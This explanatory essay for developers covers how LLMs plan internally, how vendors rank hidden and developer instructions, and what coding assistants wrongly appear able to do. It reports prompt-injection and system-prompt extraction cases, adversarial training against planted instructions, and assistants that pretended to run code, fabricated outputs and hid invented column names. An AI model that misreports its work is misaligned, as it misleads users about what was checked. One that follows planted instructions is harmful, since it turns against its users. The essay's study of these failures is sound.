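The theory combines a fact about output, a fact about training and a conclusion about ability. A model produces its output one token at a time, but this doesn't show whether it plans ahead, just as making one move at a time doesn't show how far ahead a chess player is looking.

Pretraining rewards prediction, but most of the models that developers use have also been through post-training. Companies also train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Such a model still outputs probabilities for tokens, but those probabilities no longer simply estimate how a person would have continued the text.

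Neither fact implies that a model cannot plan, reason or produce anything new. The next-token loss depends only on the probabilities, not on how the model arrives at them. If two models both give "27" a probability of 0.99 after the line of code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, each has a loss of −log 0.99, or about 0.01, even if one has memorised the line and the other has calculated the answer. They will differ on lines that neither has seen, because memorisation doesn't help there. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many to store, so a model that reliably adds them without a calculator must contain some procedure for adding.

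Training doesn't guarantee that a model will find such a procedure, as GPT-3's five-digit sums show, so Hinton's argument is also too strong. Training rewards understanding wherever it improves prediction, but a model may get most of that improvement from something shallower. The essay *Against LLM reductionism* argues that phrases like "just autocomplete" are partly true but also imply claims that are false or at least not obvious, such as that models can only memorise.

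Keller and Eisenmann compare training with evolution, which selects for little more than survival and reproduction yet has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. The comparison shows that a simple objective can lead to complicated behaviour, but finding out whether this has happened in a language model requires looking inside one.

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes an early experiment with the board game Othello. Researchers gave a language model sequences of moves and found that it predicted the next moves well. They then trained probes, which are small separate classifiers that receive only the model's internal activity, and used them to read off the state of the board, though nobody had ever shown the model a board. But probes based on "black" and "white" squares gave very different results from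 those based on "my" and "your", so a probe can fail simply because researchers are looking for the wrong concept.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

A probe can show that a model's activity contains some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

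The researchers built a replacement model that approximates Claude's internal activity using 30 million features. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". For a given prompt, they then traced which features influenced one another and the output, and drew the connections in a diagram called an attribution graph. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they treated it as a hypothesis about Claude and tested it by suppressing or adding features in Claude itself.

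In one prompt, the researchers asked Claude for a rhyming couplet and supplied the opening line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could write such a line by improvising until the last word and then looking for one that rhymes and makes sense, or by picking the rhyme first and writing towards it. The researchers expected improvisation and had set out to show that the model didn't plan, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a shorter account of the work.

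The graph pointed the other way. At the line break, before Claude had produced any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers then intervened at that point:

- When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit".
- When they suppressed both rhymes and added a "green" feature taken from another poem, Claude wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed.
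- When they made the same change at other tokens, it had no effect on the last word.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons, which helped produce "like a" in the middle of the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the line with the added word 70% of the time. One poem opened with a silver moon casting its gentle light. Claude's second line originally ended in "night", but with "rabbit" added, it ended in "the path of a lone white rabbit".

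Looking ahead contradicts the idea that a model deals with each word only when it gets there. But it is consistent with next-token training, because it improves predictions. Poets usually know their rhyme before they finish the line, so the rhyme affects the words leading up to it. A model that anticipates "rabbit" can therefore assign a higher probability to "like a", which lowers its loss on poetry.

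### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a prompt that a model could complete from memory. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude answers "Austin". It might be recalling a similar sentence from training, or it might first identify the state as Texas and then find its capital.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features. Separately, the word "capital" activated features that push the model to name a capital. Together, these led to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

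In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce this answer, so the model must have been using the state as an intermediate step.

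The graph also showed some memorisation, in direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed Texas. The researchers concluded that this shortcut and the two-step route operate in parallel. Anthropic's shorter account understates the memorisation when it describes the model as combining facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". Someone who believes that models rely only on familiar associations is partly right even about this example, but the model also combined facts.

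### How far the experiments reach

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, which they acknowledge are a biased sample. Even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what happens in the model. The replacement model doesn't reproduce Claude's activity exactly, and it takes some of Claude's internal workings as given. In the poetry study, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. Their tools may have missed such features in the rest, or the model may not always plan. In 2025 it also took a few hours of human work to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, which made the method impractical for tracing an afternoon's session with a coding agent.

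Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs, and despite these limits, a single clear case is enough to refute the claim that a next-token predictor cannot plan ahead or take an intermediate step. It doesn't show how often models do these things, or whether they do them when writing code. The plan in the couplet covered fewer than a dozen words. The experiments studied one small model from 2024, so they don't show how the much more capable models of 2026 plan. But newer models would not lose the ability to plan merely because they still produce output one token at a time.

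### Whether "plan" is the right word

In everyday use, "planning" means more than having a later word in mind. The philosophers Friedman and Duede object to a common way of finding mental states in models. Researchers list what a belief, desire or intention normally does, look for an internal state that does the same things, and conclude that the model has that belief, desire or intention. Friedman and Duede think internal evidence is too fragile to support this conclusion because it usually fits other descriptions equally well.

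Believing something is different from accepting it. A developer may accept that the server will stay up during a demo, and act accordingly, without believing it. To tell the two apart, an observer has to change the evidence or the stakes and see what the developer does. A probe that finds a statement represented as "true" inside a model can't show whether the model believes the statement or only accepts it.

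Friedman and Duede make a similar point about the couplet. They discuss Williams's argument that the chosen rhyme falls short of a human intention because the unused rhyme still influences how the model writes the line. Someone who has committed to a plan is supposed to have stopped weighing the alternatives. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a Plan B and carry out Plan A in a way that leaves the other option open. The same internal activity could therefore be evidence against an intention or exactly what a sensible planner would show. They propose starting from behaviour, by observing what a model does as researchers vary its prompts, tools, context and training. Borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, they say that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. They still consider interpretability worth pursuing, but not as the largest part of the answer.

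The causal experiments address part of this objection. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as their most important evidence, partly because their technique guarantees some of the internal effects in advance. It didn't guarantee that Claude would write a new line leading up to "habit". The experiment therefore supports the modest claim that the model represents a later word in advance and that this representation helps determine the words in between. It doesn't show that Claude intends anything, or that it would stick to its choice if the conversation changed. Friedman and Duede know that researchers can intervene in this way, but they criticise such studies for looking at one representation in isolation.

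The modest claim is enough to refute the next-word theory, but it does little to help a developer who wants to know whether a coding agent will follow a migration plan for two hundred steps. To find that out, someone has to run the agent on long migrations and see where it departs from the plan.

### New results in mathematics

The theory's claim that models can't produce anything new has held up worst. *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) described GPT-3's method as something like "a massive act of cutting and pasting". Read literally, that description was already doubtful in 2023, when Chiang noted that most of GPT-3's correct sums did not appear anywhere on the Web. But a correct sum is hardly an original idea. Mathematics also allows a harder test, because an expert or a proof-checking program can establish whether a result is right, and a search of the literature can establish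 whether anyone had it before.

Lin cites two systems that pair a language model with an automatic evaluator. FunSearch found new mathematical constructions. AlphaEvolve worked on 67 problems in several branches of mathematics. It matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved on a few.

In 2026, AI systems began to settle famous open problems. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed, fails in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that the proof checker Lean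 can verify. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to approximate the best solution to many optimisation problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had spent years on the conjecture, considered the proof's construction completely new.

If a model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, the proof would still be a series of predicted tokens. The theory is therefore compatible with any achievement in text, so a developer can't use it to predict which tasks a model will fail.

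A better objection is that the model didn't do this alone. Lin attributes the novelty in systems like FunSearch to search guided by an evaluator. But an evaluator can only score or reject what it receives, so something still has to propose candidates worth scoring. Tao's remark about brute force suggests that blind guesses would not have been good enough. Lin adds that this kind of search works best when the criteria for success are explicit, and less well when they are vague or disputed. In software, a failing test or a target response time provides a clear criterion, but a request to make the settings page less confusing does not.

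### What the theory gets right

The theory correctly leads people to expect wording to matter. Marcus and Davis had GPT-3 continue a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 wrote, "You are now dead." When they added a long introduction and asked it to choose between "dangerous" and "safe" for the mixture, it correctly chose "safe". They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. Their sample was small because OpenAI had not given them access and a colleague had to run the examples. GPT-3's specific mistakes are also poor evidence about models released six years later.

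Later models had milder forms of the problem. Keller and Eisenmann describe a standard psychological test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what the person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 passed the usual version but often failed when the bag was transparent. GPT-4 passed a well-known, harder test of this kind, but models of its class sometimes failed reworded versions. A model can therefore look more capable than it is when the question is familiar. Many of the transparent-bag errors disappeared when researchers stated that the person could see the contents. Developers can likewise state requirements that a human colleague would infer, such as that a cleanup script must not delete files that are still in use.

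The theory also explains why models make things up. Pretraining always requires the model to guess the next word, and Anthropic accepts that this encourages invention, which later training reduces but doesn't eliminate. The guesses tend to be plausible because pretraining rewards plausibility. For example, a model that doesn't know the name of a library function may invent one that follows the library's naming conventions. The name looks right until someone checks it against the documentation or the installed package.

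The model can't make that comparison if it has only its weights and the prompt. Bender and colleagues were right that fluency doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the text.

A deployed system can check sources outside the model. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connected OpenAI's Codex model to online genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A coding agent that runs the test suite also gets information from outside the model. A developer who remembers that the model "only predicts words" has good reason to doubt its claim that the tests pass, but much less reason to doubt the test runner's output.

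## The theory of a hidden priority stack

When a model ignores a clear instruction, some developers believe the vendor has placed a hidden, ordered list of rules above theirs. In this theory, when two instructions conflict, the model looks up which one ranks higher and obeys it. The theory is more specific than "it only predicts words," which doesn't explain much about why the model ignored the instruction. It also resembles systems developers regularly work with, such as firewalls, which typically check their rules in order and apply the first one that matches.

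This theory is closer to the truth than most, because vendors do add instructions that developers can't see and rank instructions by source. But a language model doesn't apply that ranking as consistently as a firewall applies its rules, so the theory is a poor guide to when the model will follow an instruction.

### The "Super Prompt" thread

A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How much control do you really have over your chatbot?*, shows how a developer can arrive at the theory. The poster had found that chatbots sometimes misbehave no matter how often developers rewrite the system prompt, and suggested that a hidden "Super Prompt" outranks it. On this theory, a customer support bot might act unpredictably because its instructions conflict with text its developer can't read.

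The evidence came from the model's own answers. The author admitted that some of them looked like hallucinations, but gave another example in which a prompt told the model it was the character Venom. The author thought the model still understood that it was an assistant with certain characteristics. The author also conceded that there might be no Super Prompt and the behaviour might come from training.

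Another developer replied that a model has learned what system prompts look like, so its ability to write one is not evidence that it has a hidden one: "If you know how to change a tire, are you a car?" Suppose a model produces a convincing "hidden prompt" 90% of the time when one exists and 80% of the time when none does. By Bayes' rule, a developer who thought a hidden prompt was 50% likely should, after seeing a convincing one, raise that estimate only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%.

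In the same reply, the commenter said that a hidden system message does exist, citing about 1,000 tokens that seemed to be missing from the context window of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. This is a better kind of evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's description of itself, though a vendor could reserve tokens for other reasons.

Someone else linked to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduces the company's public description of how its models should behave. After reading it, the author added a correction saying that the "Super Prompt" was really called "platform-level instructions". The author had been right that something ranks above a developer's prompt, but learned this from the documentation. The model's answers could have looked much the same if nothing ranked above that prompt.

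Even the correction confuses a rule's level of authority with how the rule reaches the model. In the version that Mowshowitz describes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the chain of command had five levels, with "Platform" at the top. A Platform rule may reach the model as a hidden message, but OpenAI can also train it into the weights, in which case there is no hidden text to find.

### Messages that developers can't see

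A developer who calls a model through an API sends a list of messages, each labelled with a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns the "system" role to OpenAI, "developer" to whoever builds the application, and "user" to the person typing. "Assistant" marks the model's replies, and "tool" marks the output of programs, such as a search or a test run. OpenAI states that it may insert system messages, and that developers may not know these messages exist or what they contain.

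Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, found a way to detect a hidden prompt. On 15 August 2025, Willison sent GPT-5 the words "current date" through the API, and it returned the correct date. The model's weights can't contain the current date, so either something had put it in the context or the model had guessed it. Even a model that knew the year would guess the day correctly only about once in 365 tries. A developer who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the context contained a date should now be more than 99% sure that it did.

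Willison then added a system prompt that said "speak french", and GPT-5 gave the date in French. His prompt had therefore not replaced the hidden one. But the two prompts didn't conflict, so the test doesn't show which one GPT-5 would follow if they did.

Another developer, Tommy Hughes, extracted what appeared to be the full hidden text, which set "oververbosity", or wordiness, at 3 out of 10. Willison could not confirm the text but thought it was probably accurate, partly because a similar prompt had leaked from ChatGPT. When he asked GPT-5 about its oververbosity setting without mentioning a number, the reply was "about 3/10". This fits the extracted text, although a model might also give a low number because it tends to be concise.

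Willison presumed that the hidden instructions took precedence over the developer's. But if the extracted text is genuine, its length setting was only a default, and the model was supposed to follow any length that the developer or user asked for. A hidden instruction can therefore appear above a developer's prompt without overriding it.

Hidden text can also weaken users' instructions. When ChatGPT introduced custom instructions in July 2023, a developer known as swyx extracted the text that OpenAI had wrapped around them. *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented* (Willison, 2023) quotes this text, which described the user's profile as "not relevant to 99% of requests" and told the model to consider whether each request was related to it. This wording may have made ChatGPT ignore profiles, as some users suspected, but it is more than three years old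 and isn't evidence of how the product works today.

### OpenAI's published order

The October 2025 Model Spec assigns every instruction a level of authority:

1. Root rules, which come only from the Spec and its detailed policies, and which nothing can override.
2. System rules, which OpenAI can set or change through system messages.
3. Developer instructions.
4. User instructions.
5. Guidelines, which context alone can override.

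Tool output and quoted text have no authority by default. OpenAI's research on conflicting instructions uses a shorter order: system, developer, user, tool. A later instruction overrides an earlier one at the same level.

OpenAI prefers to put as many of its instructions as possible at the bottom of this list, whereas the theory of a hidden stack is mainly about the top. For example, a user can override the guideline against swearing by asking for a realistic pirate. A developer who dislikes such a default should be able to change it with a plain instruction.

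OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It organises the guidance around five values and, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), retires most of the detailed rules on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged, with the Spec still the only source of root-level instructions. In a change that matters for coding agents, the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions has moved from root to user level, so users can explicitly override it.

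The new version also puts more weight on intent. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), the model should understand what people want instead of following instructions word for word. This requires judgement. For example, if a system prompt says "answer in one sentence" and a user asks for a ten-line script, the model has to decide whether the developer meant the rule to cover code.

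### Why the order is not a lookup

OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The Spec describes the behaviour the company wants, not the mechanism that produces it. OpenAI says its models fall short of the Spec because training can lag behind it, accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, miss unusual situations, or generalise in unintended ways. In October 2026, the company repeated that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

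Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, write the desired behaviour as a formula. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses. Then take the roles in order of priority, where Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy role i:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the developer asks for valid JSON and the user asks for the word "kiwi". The model can satisfy both, so it should return JSON that contains "kiwi". If the user asks for plain prose instead, the model can't satisfy both and should ignore the user's request. If the user asks for "kiwi" and prose in the same message, the formula, read literally, would discard both requests, because it treats all of a role's instructions as a block. But the paper's explanation makes clear that the model should ignore only the request for prose.

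A language model receives all the messages as one sequence of tokens, with markers that show where each role's text begins. Training makes responses that follow the ranking of those roles more likely. A rule engine would store each rule separately, compare the ranks and give the same result every time, but in a language model the ranking is a learned tendency. Its strength depends on the model, the wording, the type of instruction and the length of the conversation.

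The difference matters most over many requests. If a model follows the developer in 95% of conflicts, and the conflicts are independent, it has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of getting through 20 of them without a failure, and a 0.6% chance of getting through 100. Real failures are not independent, since a user who finds a phrase that overrides the developer's instructions can use it again.

### Training a model to rank instructions

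Researchers at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) summarises their method as training models to follow lower-priority requests that were compatible with higher-priority ones and to ignore those that conflicted. Other groups have since built their own training sets.

OpenAI's newer method uses reinforcement learning. The company's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) illustrates the aim with a maths tutor. The developer tells the model to help without giving away the answer, and the user asks for the solution to x² + 2x + 1 = 0, "pretty please". The model should follow the developer, for example by factoring the equation and asking what value makes (x + 1) equal zero, rather than follow the user and reply "x = −1".

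Rewarding the right choice is difficult. A model may fail because the task is too hard rather than because it ranked the instructions wrongly. A second model judging the answers can make mistakes. And a model can earn rewards by refusing everything that looks suspicious. Guo and colleagues therefore chose easy tasks that a short Python program could grade, such as answering only in JSON. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure.

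For each task, a separate attacking model wrote a lower-priority message designed to make the model being trained break the rule. The attacker tested the message and revised it, up to a fixed number of attempts. The other model then trained on the resulting message. As that model improved, the attacks became harder to resist.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini in this way. Its average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its resistance to people who adapted their attacks as they went rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Some of the other results were less encouraging:

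| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| System message against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer message against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System message against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Chat win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The third row is directly relevant to the "Super Prompt" because it covers conflicts between the vendor's level and the developer's. Training left the score at 0.86, which means the model failed about one test in seven. So OpenAI's instructions don't always prevail, even where they outrank the developer's. The last two rows suggest that people liked the answers slightly less when the ranking was stricter.

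### How often models follow the higher instruction

Measurements from outside OpenAI vary widely. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Llama, on simple conflicts, such as a system message asking for at least ten sentences and a user message asking for fewer than five. The models followed these instructions 75% to 91% of the time when given only one. When two conflicted, they followed the system message in only 9.6% to 45.8% of cases on average. They seldom mentioned the conflict, so a developer reading the output might not have noticed it.

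The best models of 2026 did much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. On average, the models followed the system message in 84.6% of its conflicts with the user. They kept to the user's task in 69.6% of conflicts with instructions hidden in tool output, such as a line in a code repository's README file. Without a conflict, they succeeded 96.6% and 98.3% of the time, respectively, so most failures came from the conflict, not the difficulty of the task.

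Models varied widely around these averages. GPT-5.4 followed the system message 98.3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction planted in tool output, while the open-weight Qwen 3 235B resisted 5.4%. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% against user instructions but only 61.2% against instructions in tool output, so a model that obeys its system prompt well can still follow instructions planted in a README.

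The wording of a system prompt also affects how often a model follows its rules. When the model was directly asked to break a rule, compliance with the rule averaged 78.3% if the prompt simply stated it and 93.2% if the prompt added clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override it. Adding a scripted refusal lowered the score to 85.0%, but the model then had to produce the script as well as obey the rule, so the lower score doesn't show that it broke the original rule more often.

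Those tests used a single message from the user. In longer conversations, a model can stop following a rule. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, gave Google's Gemma 4 31B a system prompt that required English and a final message that asked for French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time with one harmless exchange in between, and never with eight. Yet when the researchers asked it directly whether the instructions conflicted, it was almost always right. The task was artificial, and the model failed fairly rarely on their broader set of formatting rules, but those failures also became more common as the distance between the conflicting instructions grew.

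Kariyappa and Suh also used models' written reasoning to find where they went wrong. Sometimes the reasoning left out the system prompt's rule, which happened more often in long conversations. Sometimes it mentioned both instructions but ranked them wrongly. In other cases the reasoning reached the right decision, but the answer broke the rule. For example, one model noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal a secret access code in its system prompt, but included the code when the user asked for pseudocode describing the prompt. Written reasoning is not a perfect record of what happens inside a model, and Kariyappa and Suh treat it only as evidence. Still, a model that simply looked up instructions in a ranked list would not reach the right decision and then give an answer that contradicts it.

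### Looking for the ranking inside a model

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) looked in models' internal activity for signs of the choice between conflicting instructions. They first tested eight models on 41 conflicting pairs, such as instructions to use JSON and to use plain prose. The models followed the system message in 10% to 96% of conflicts, though they followed each instruction at least 94% of the time when it was given alone.

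To find out whether the system role made a difference, the researchers compared these results with a version in which both instructions came from the user. Putting an instruction in the system message made three models more likely to follow it and three others, including two Llama models, less likely. It made almost no difference in the remaining two. One of those two, Gemma 3 27B, has no separate system role. Its software pastes the system prompt into the user's message, so the model has no marker for ranking one above the other.

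Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message least often. The researchers trained probes on its internal activity just before it began to answer, and the best one predicted with 97% accuracy which instruction it would follow. A classifier given only the instructions involved and how the prompt worded them reached 80%, so the activity contains information about the outcome beyond those surface facts. Probes on two other models gave similar results.

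The researchers then tried to change the outcome. On four of the conflicts, Llama normally followed the system message in 13.2% of its coherent answers. When they added the average of four probe directions, one for each conflict, to its activity partway through the network, the figure rose to 53.0%. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 15.6%, so a signal that predicts the choice does not necessarily control it.

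These results partly support the idea that a model settles conflicts between instructions internally, but not the idea that it stores a list of rules. The probes predicted which instruction the model would follow, but the most effective intervention failed completely in two of the eight setups. The causal test also covered only one small model and four conflicts over format and style. Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether the intervention would work for safety rules.

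### Misplaced guarantees and misplaced blame

A developer who thinks the model just looks up which instruction ranks highest may put "never call any tools" in a system prompt and assume the model will obey it. In IH-Benchmark, that blanket ban held only 53.2% of the time on average, compared with 89.5% for a ban on one specific tool. A developer who wants no tool calls can leave the tools out of the request. A shop that limits refunds to £50 can enforce the limit in the code that issues them, and a secret that users must not see doesn't belong in the prompt. Relying on the ranking is most dangerous when a model reads text from strangers. Balp-Straffon and colleagues cite EchoLeak, an attack in which a malicious email overrode a system's instructions and leaked confidential files without the victim clicking anything.

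Developers can also make the opposite mistake, blaming a hidden override for a fault in their own prompt. In *Response Endpoint*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer gave GPT-4.1 nano two conflicting rules in one request. The developer used the API's "instructions" setting to tell it to answer only "Apple", and a message with the developer role to tell it to answer only "Pear". The model answered "Pear", which the developer thought contradicted the documentation, because it said "instructions" would take priority over the input.

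Other users worked out a simpler explanation. The API turns the "instructions" setting into a developer message and places it before the others. The developer's two rules therefore had equal authority, and "Pear" came later, so the result matched the published order. But people in the thread still fell back easily on the idea of a hidden stack. The user who explained the order of the messages also complained about OpenAI "jamming up the AI with unwanted things" ahead of them.

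The same developer had run another test, in which an earlier message required the answer "apple" and the "instructions" setting asked for capitals. The model wrote "APPLE" in eight runs out of ten. Ten runs are too few to estimate the rate, but the mixed results are evidence against a fixed rule, which would have produced the same answer every time given the same input. The developer suspected that the model might have treated the lowercase "apple" in the prompt as an instruction, which is plausible and doesn't require hidden rules.

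Ordinary coding projects contain similar conflicts. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) examines contradictions between CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, two files in which developers leave standing instructions for coding agents. It also cites benchmarks in which models followed instructions less reliably as the context grew longer and the instructions more complicated. If an agent starts ignoring a naming rule partway through a session, the cause may therefore be a contradictory rule in a second file or the length of the session.

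A developer can check these possibilities before blaming the vendor. If the model breaks the rule even when it is the only instruction in a short prompt, the rule may be unclear or too hard. If the model follows the rule there but not in the full prompt, removing the other instructions one at a time, and running each version several times, should show which one interferes. The developer can also run the full prompt on an open-weight model, where every input token is visible. If that model fails in the same way, the prompt is probably the cause. If it succeeds, a hidden message is one possible explanation, but the two models' different training is another.

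## Mistaken beliefs about memory, tools and access

Besides theories about how a model arrives at its answers, developers have beliefs about what the system can do, such as whether it can open a link, run a program or recall yesterday's conversation. These abilities depend on the deployed system as well as the model, so they vary between products that look almost identical. A developer who misjudges these abilities may accept code because they think the assistant has run it, or paste in a password because they think it won't be kept.

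### Eight abilities the assistant didn't have

The most detailed evidence comes from *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, in which Gabrielle O'Brien and colleagues searched real conversations for requests that the assistant could not carry out. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that anonymous users had with a free chatbot running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Because the chatbot's configuration is public, the researchers knew that it could not browse the web, run code or remember earlier sessions, and that it handled only text. They could therefore be sure that a request to read a web page presupposed an ability the chatbot lacked.

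They screened 11,429 English conversations that contained Python code, and found 450 that presupposed at least one of eight missing abilities. Some conversations count towards more than one row of this table:

| Presupposed ability | Conversations | Share with an explicit refusal | Possible reliance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a link or live web page | 221 | 25.3% | Accepting code because the assistant has supposedly read the documentation |
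| Calculating like a calculator | 85 | 25.9% | Using a number without recalculating it |
| Running code | 84 | 35.7% | Skipping a test because the assistant has supposedly run it |
| Producing images, sound or other non-text output | 62 | 62.9% | Putting a link to a non-existent picture in a document |
| Remembering earlier sessions | 8 | not reported | Leaving out a requirement agreed yesterday |
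| Acting on the user's computer | 7 | not reported | Depending on a reminder that doesn't exist |
| Knowing the latest software versions | 6 | none | Accepting code for an outdated library |
| Clearing the session on command | 5 | none | Assuming that earlier instructions no longer apply |

The logs rarely record what users did with the answers, so the last column gives plausible consequences, not observed ones. In the calculation row, a user may be wrong about the method and still get the right number, because a model can often do simple sums correctly without a calculator.

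### How the researchers labelled the conversations

O'Brien and colleagues used language models to narrow the search. One model flagged anything that might fit a category, and a second checked those flags, which left 957 conversations. A third, Claude Opus 4.7, applied the full definitions. A researcher then read the conversations and accepted, rejected or added labels. After the team removed duplicates and text in other languages, 754 conversations remained, including the 450.

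Those 450 are about 4% of the conversations screened, but the models may have missed others. The team had earlier reviewed a random sample of 500 conversations using a broader list of 11 categories. At least two researchers agreed on a possible misconception in 50 of them, or 10%.

The earlier work also showed how hard these judgements are. Four sets of labels for 29 conversations had an agreement score, or kappa, of only 0.52. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

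κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The researchers dropped three categories and tightened the definitions of the rest. On 30 new conversations, three of them scored 0.62 before discussion and 0.72 after they had talked through their differences and clarified a rule. Each pair agreed on about 95% of the possible labels, which sounds much better. But only about one possible label in ten applied, so they would have agreed about 83% of the time by chance, and (0.95 − 0.83) / (1 − 0.83) is about 0.71.

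The later scores are higher but less informative. The final human labels agreed with those from Opus at 0.87, and three co-authors who each rechecked 100 conversations agreed with the final labels at 0.91 to 0.97. In both cases the reviewers could see the labels they were checking, which makes agreement more likely.

### Refusals, qualified answers and pretended compliance

Users would probably correct these beliefs quickly if the assistant always told them what it couldn't do. O'Brien and colleagues found an explicit refusal, such as "I cannot" or "I'm unable to", in only 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7%). They counted refusals with a text search, which missed subtler hints.

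They describe four other kinds of response but did not measure how common each was. The assistant sometimes qualified its answer, for example by giving its training cutoff before suggesting the "latest" library. It sometimes did a different task, such as writing a Python script for someone who wanted a number. It also attempted tasks without mentioning its limits. One user asked for the Earth's effective temperature, got an answer of about 0.6 kelvin, which is close to absolute zero, and went on to the next problem.

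In the fifth kind of response, the assistant pretended to have complied. "Pretended" here doesn't imply that the model intended to deceive anyone. One user gave it eleven numbers and asked which added up to 389. The assistant wrote a script and then an "Output" block with two combinations. Both added up to 389, but one included a 6 and the other a 14, and neither number was on the user's list. In other conversations the assistant claimed to have tested code, reviewed a file on GitHub and set a reminder for a phone call.

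When an assistant pretends to comply, the user may also look for a fault in the wrong place. One person asked for a program to read a weather dataset from a link to Kaggle, a site that hosts datasets. The assistant couldn't open the link, so it wrote code for columns called Month, Day, Hour and Date. The file had one column for both date and time. The code named that column correctly but dropped it before using the invented ones.

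When the program failed, the user pasted in the error. The assistant replied that the columns did not seem to exist and told the user to check that the dataset had loaded correctly. It didn't say that it had made up the column names. Someone who believed the assistant had read the file would naturally suspect their own data.

A guess can also be right, which makes the belief harder to correct. The assistant used the real column names for Kaggle's well-known Titanic dataset, presumably because they appear often in its training data. A user who saw only that conversation could reasonably conclude that the assistant could open links.

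The assistant refused requests for images and other non-text output far more often than requests to read a link. A system that produces only text can't easily fake a picture, but it can write a plausible summary of a page it has never seen. This difference may affect how long users hold these beliefs. The researchers identified users by scrambled internet addresses. Of the 144 who expected the assistant to read links, 26 (18%) showed this belief in more than one conversation, while none of the 62 who asked for non-text output did so again. The researchers suggest that an obvious failure corrects the belief, but they also point out that disappointed users may have stopped using the chatbot.

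The labelling rules explain part of the difference in refusals. The researchers did not count a request for a plot if the user seemed happy with code for one, so they excluded many conversations in which the assistant had no need to refuse.

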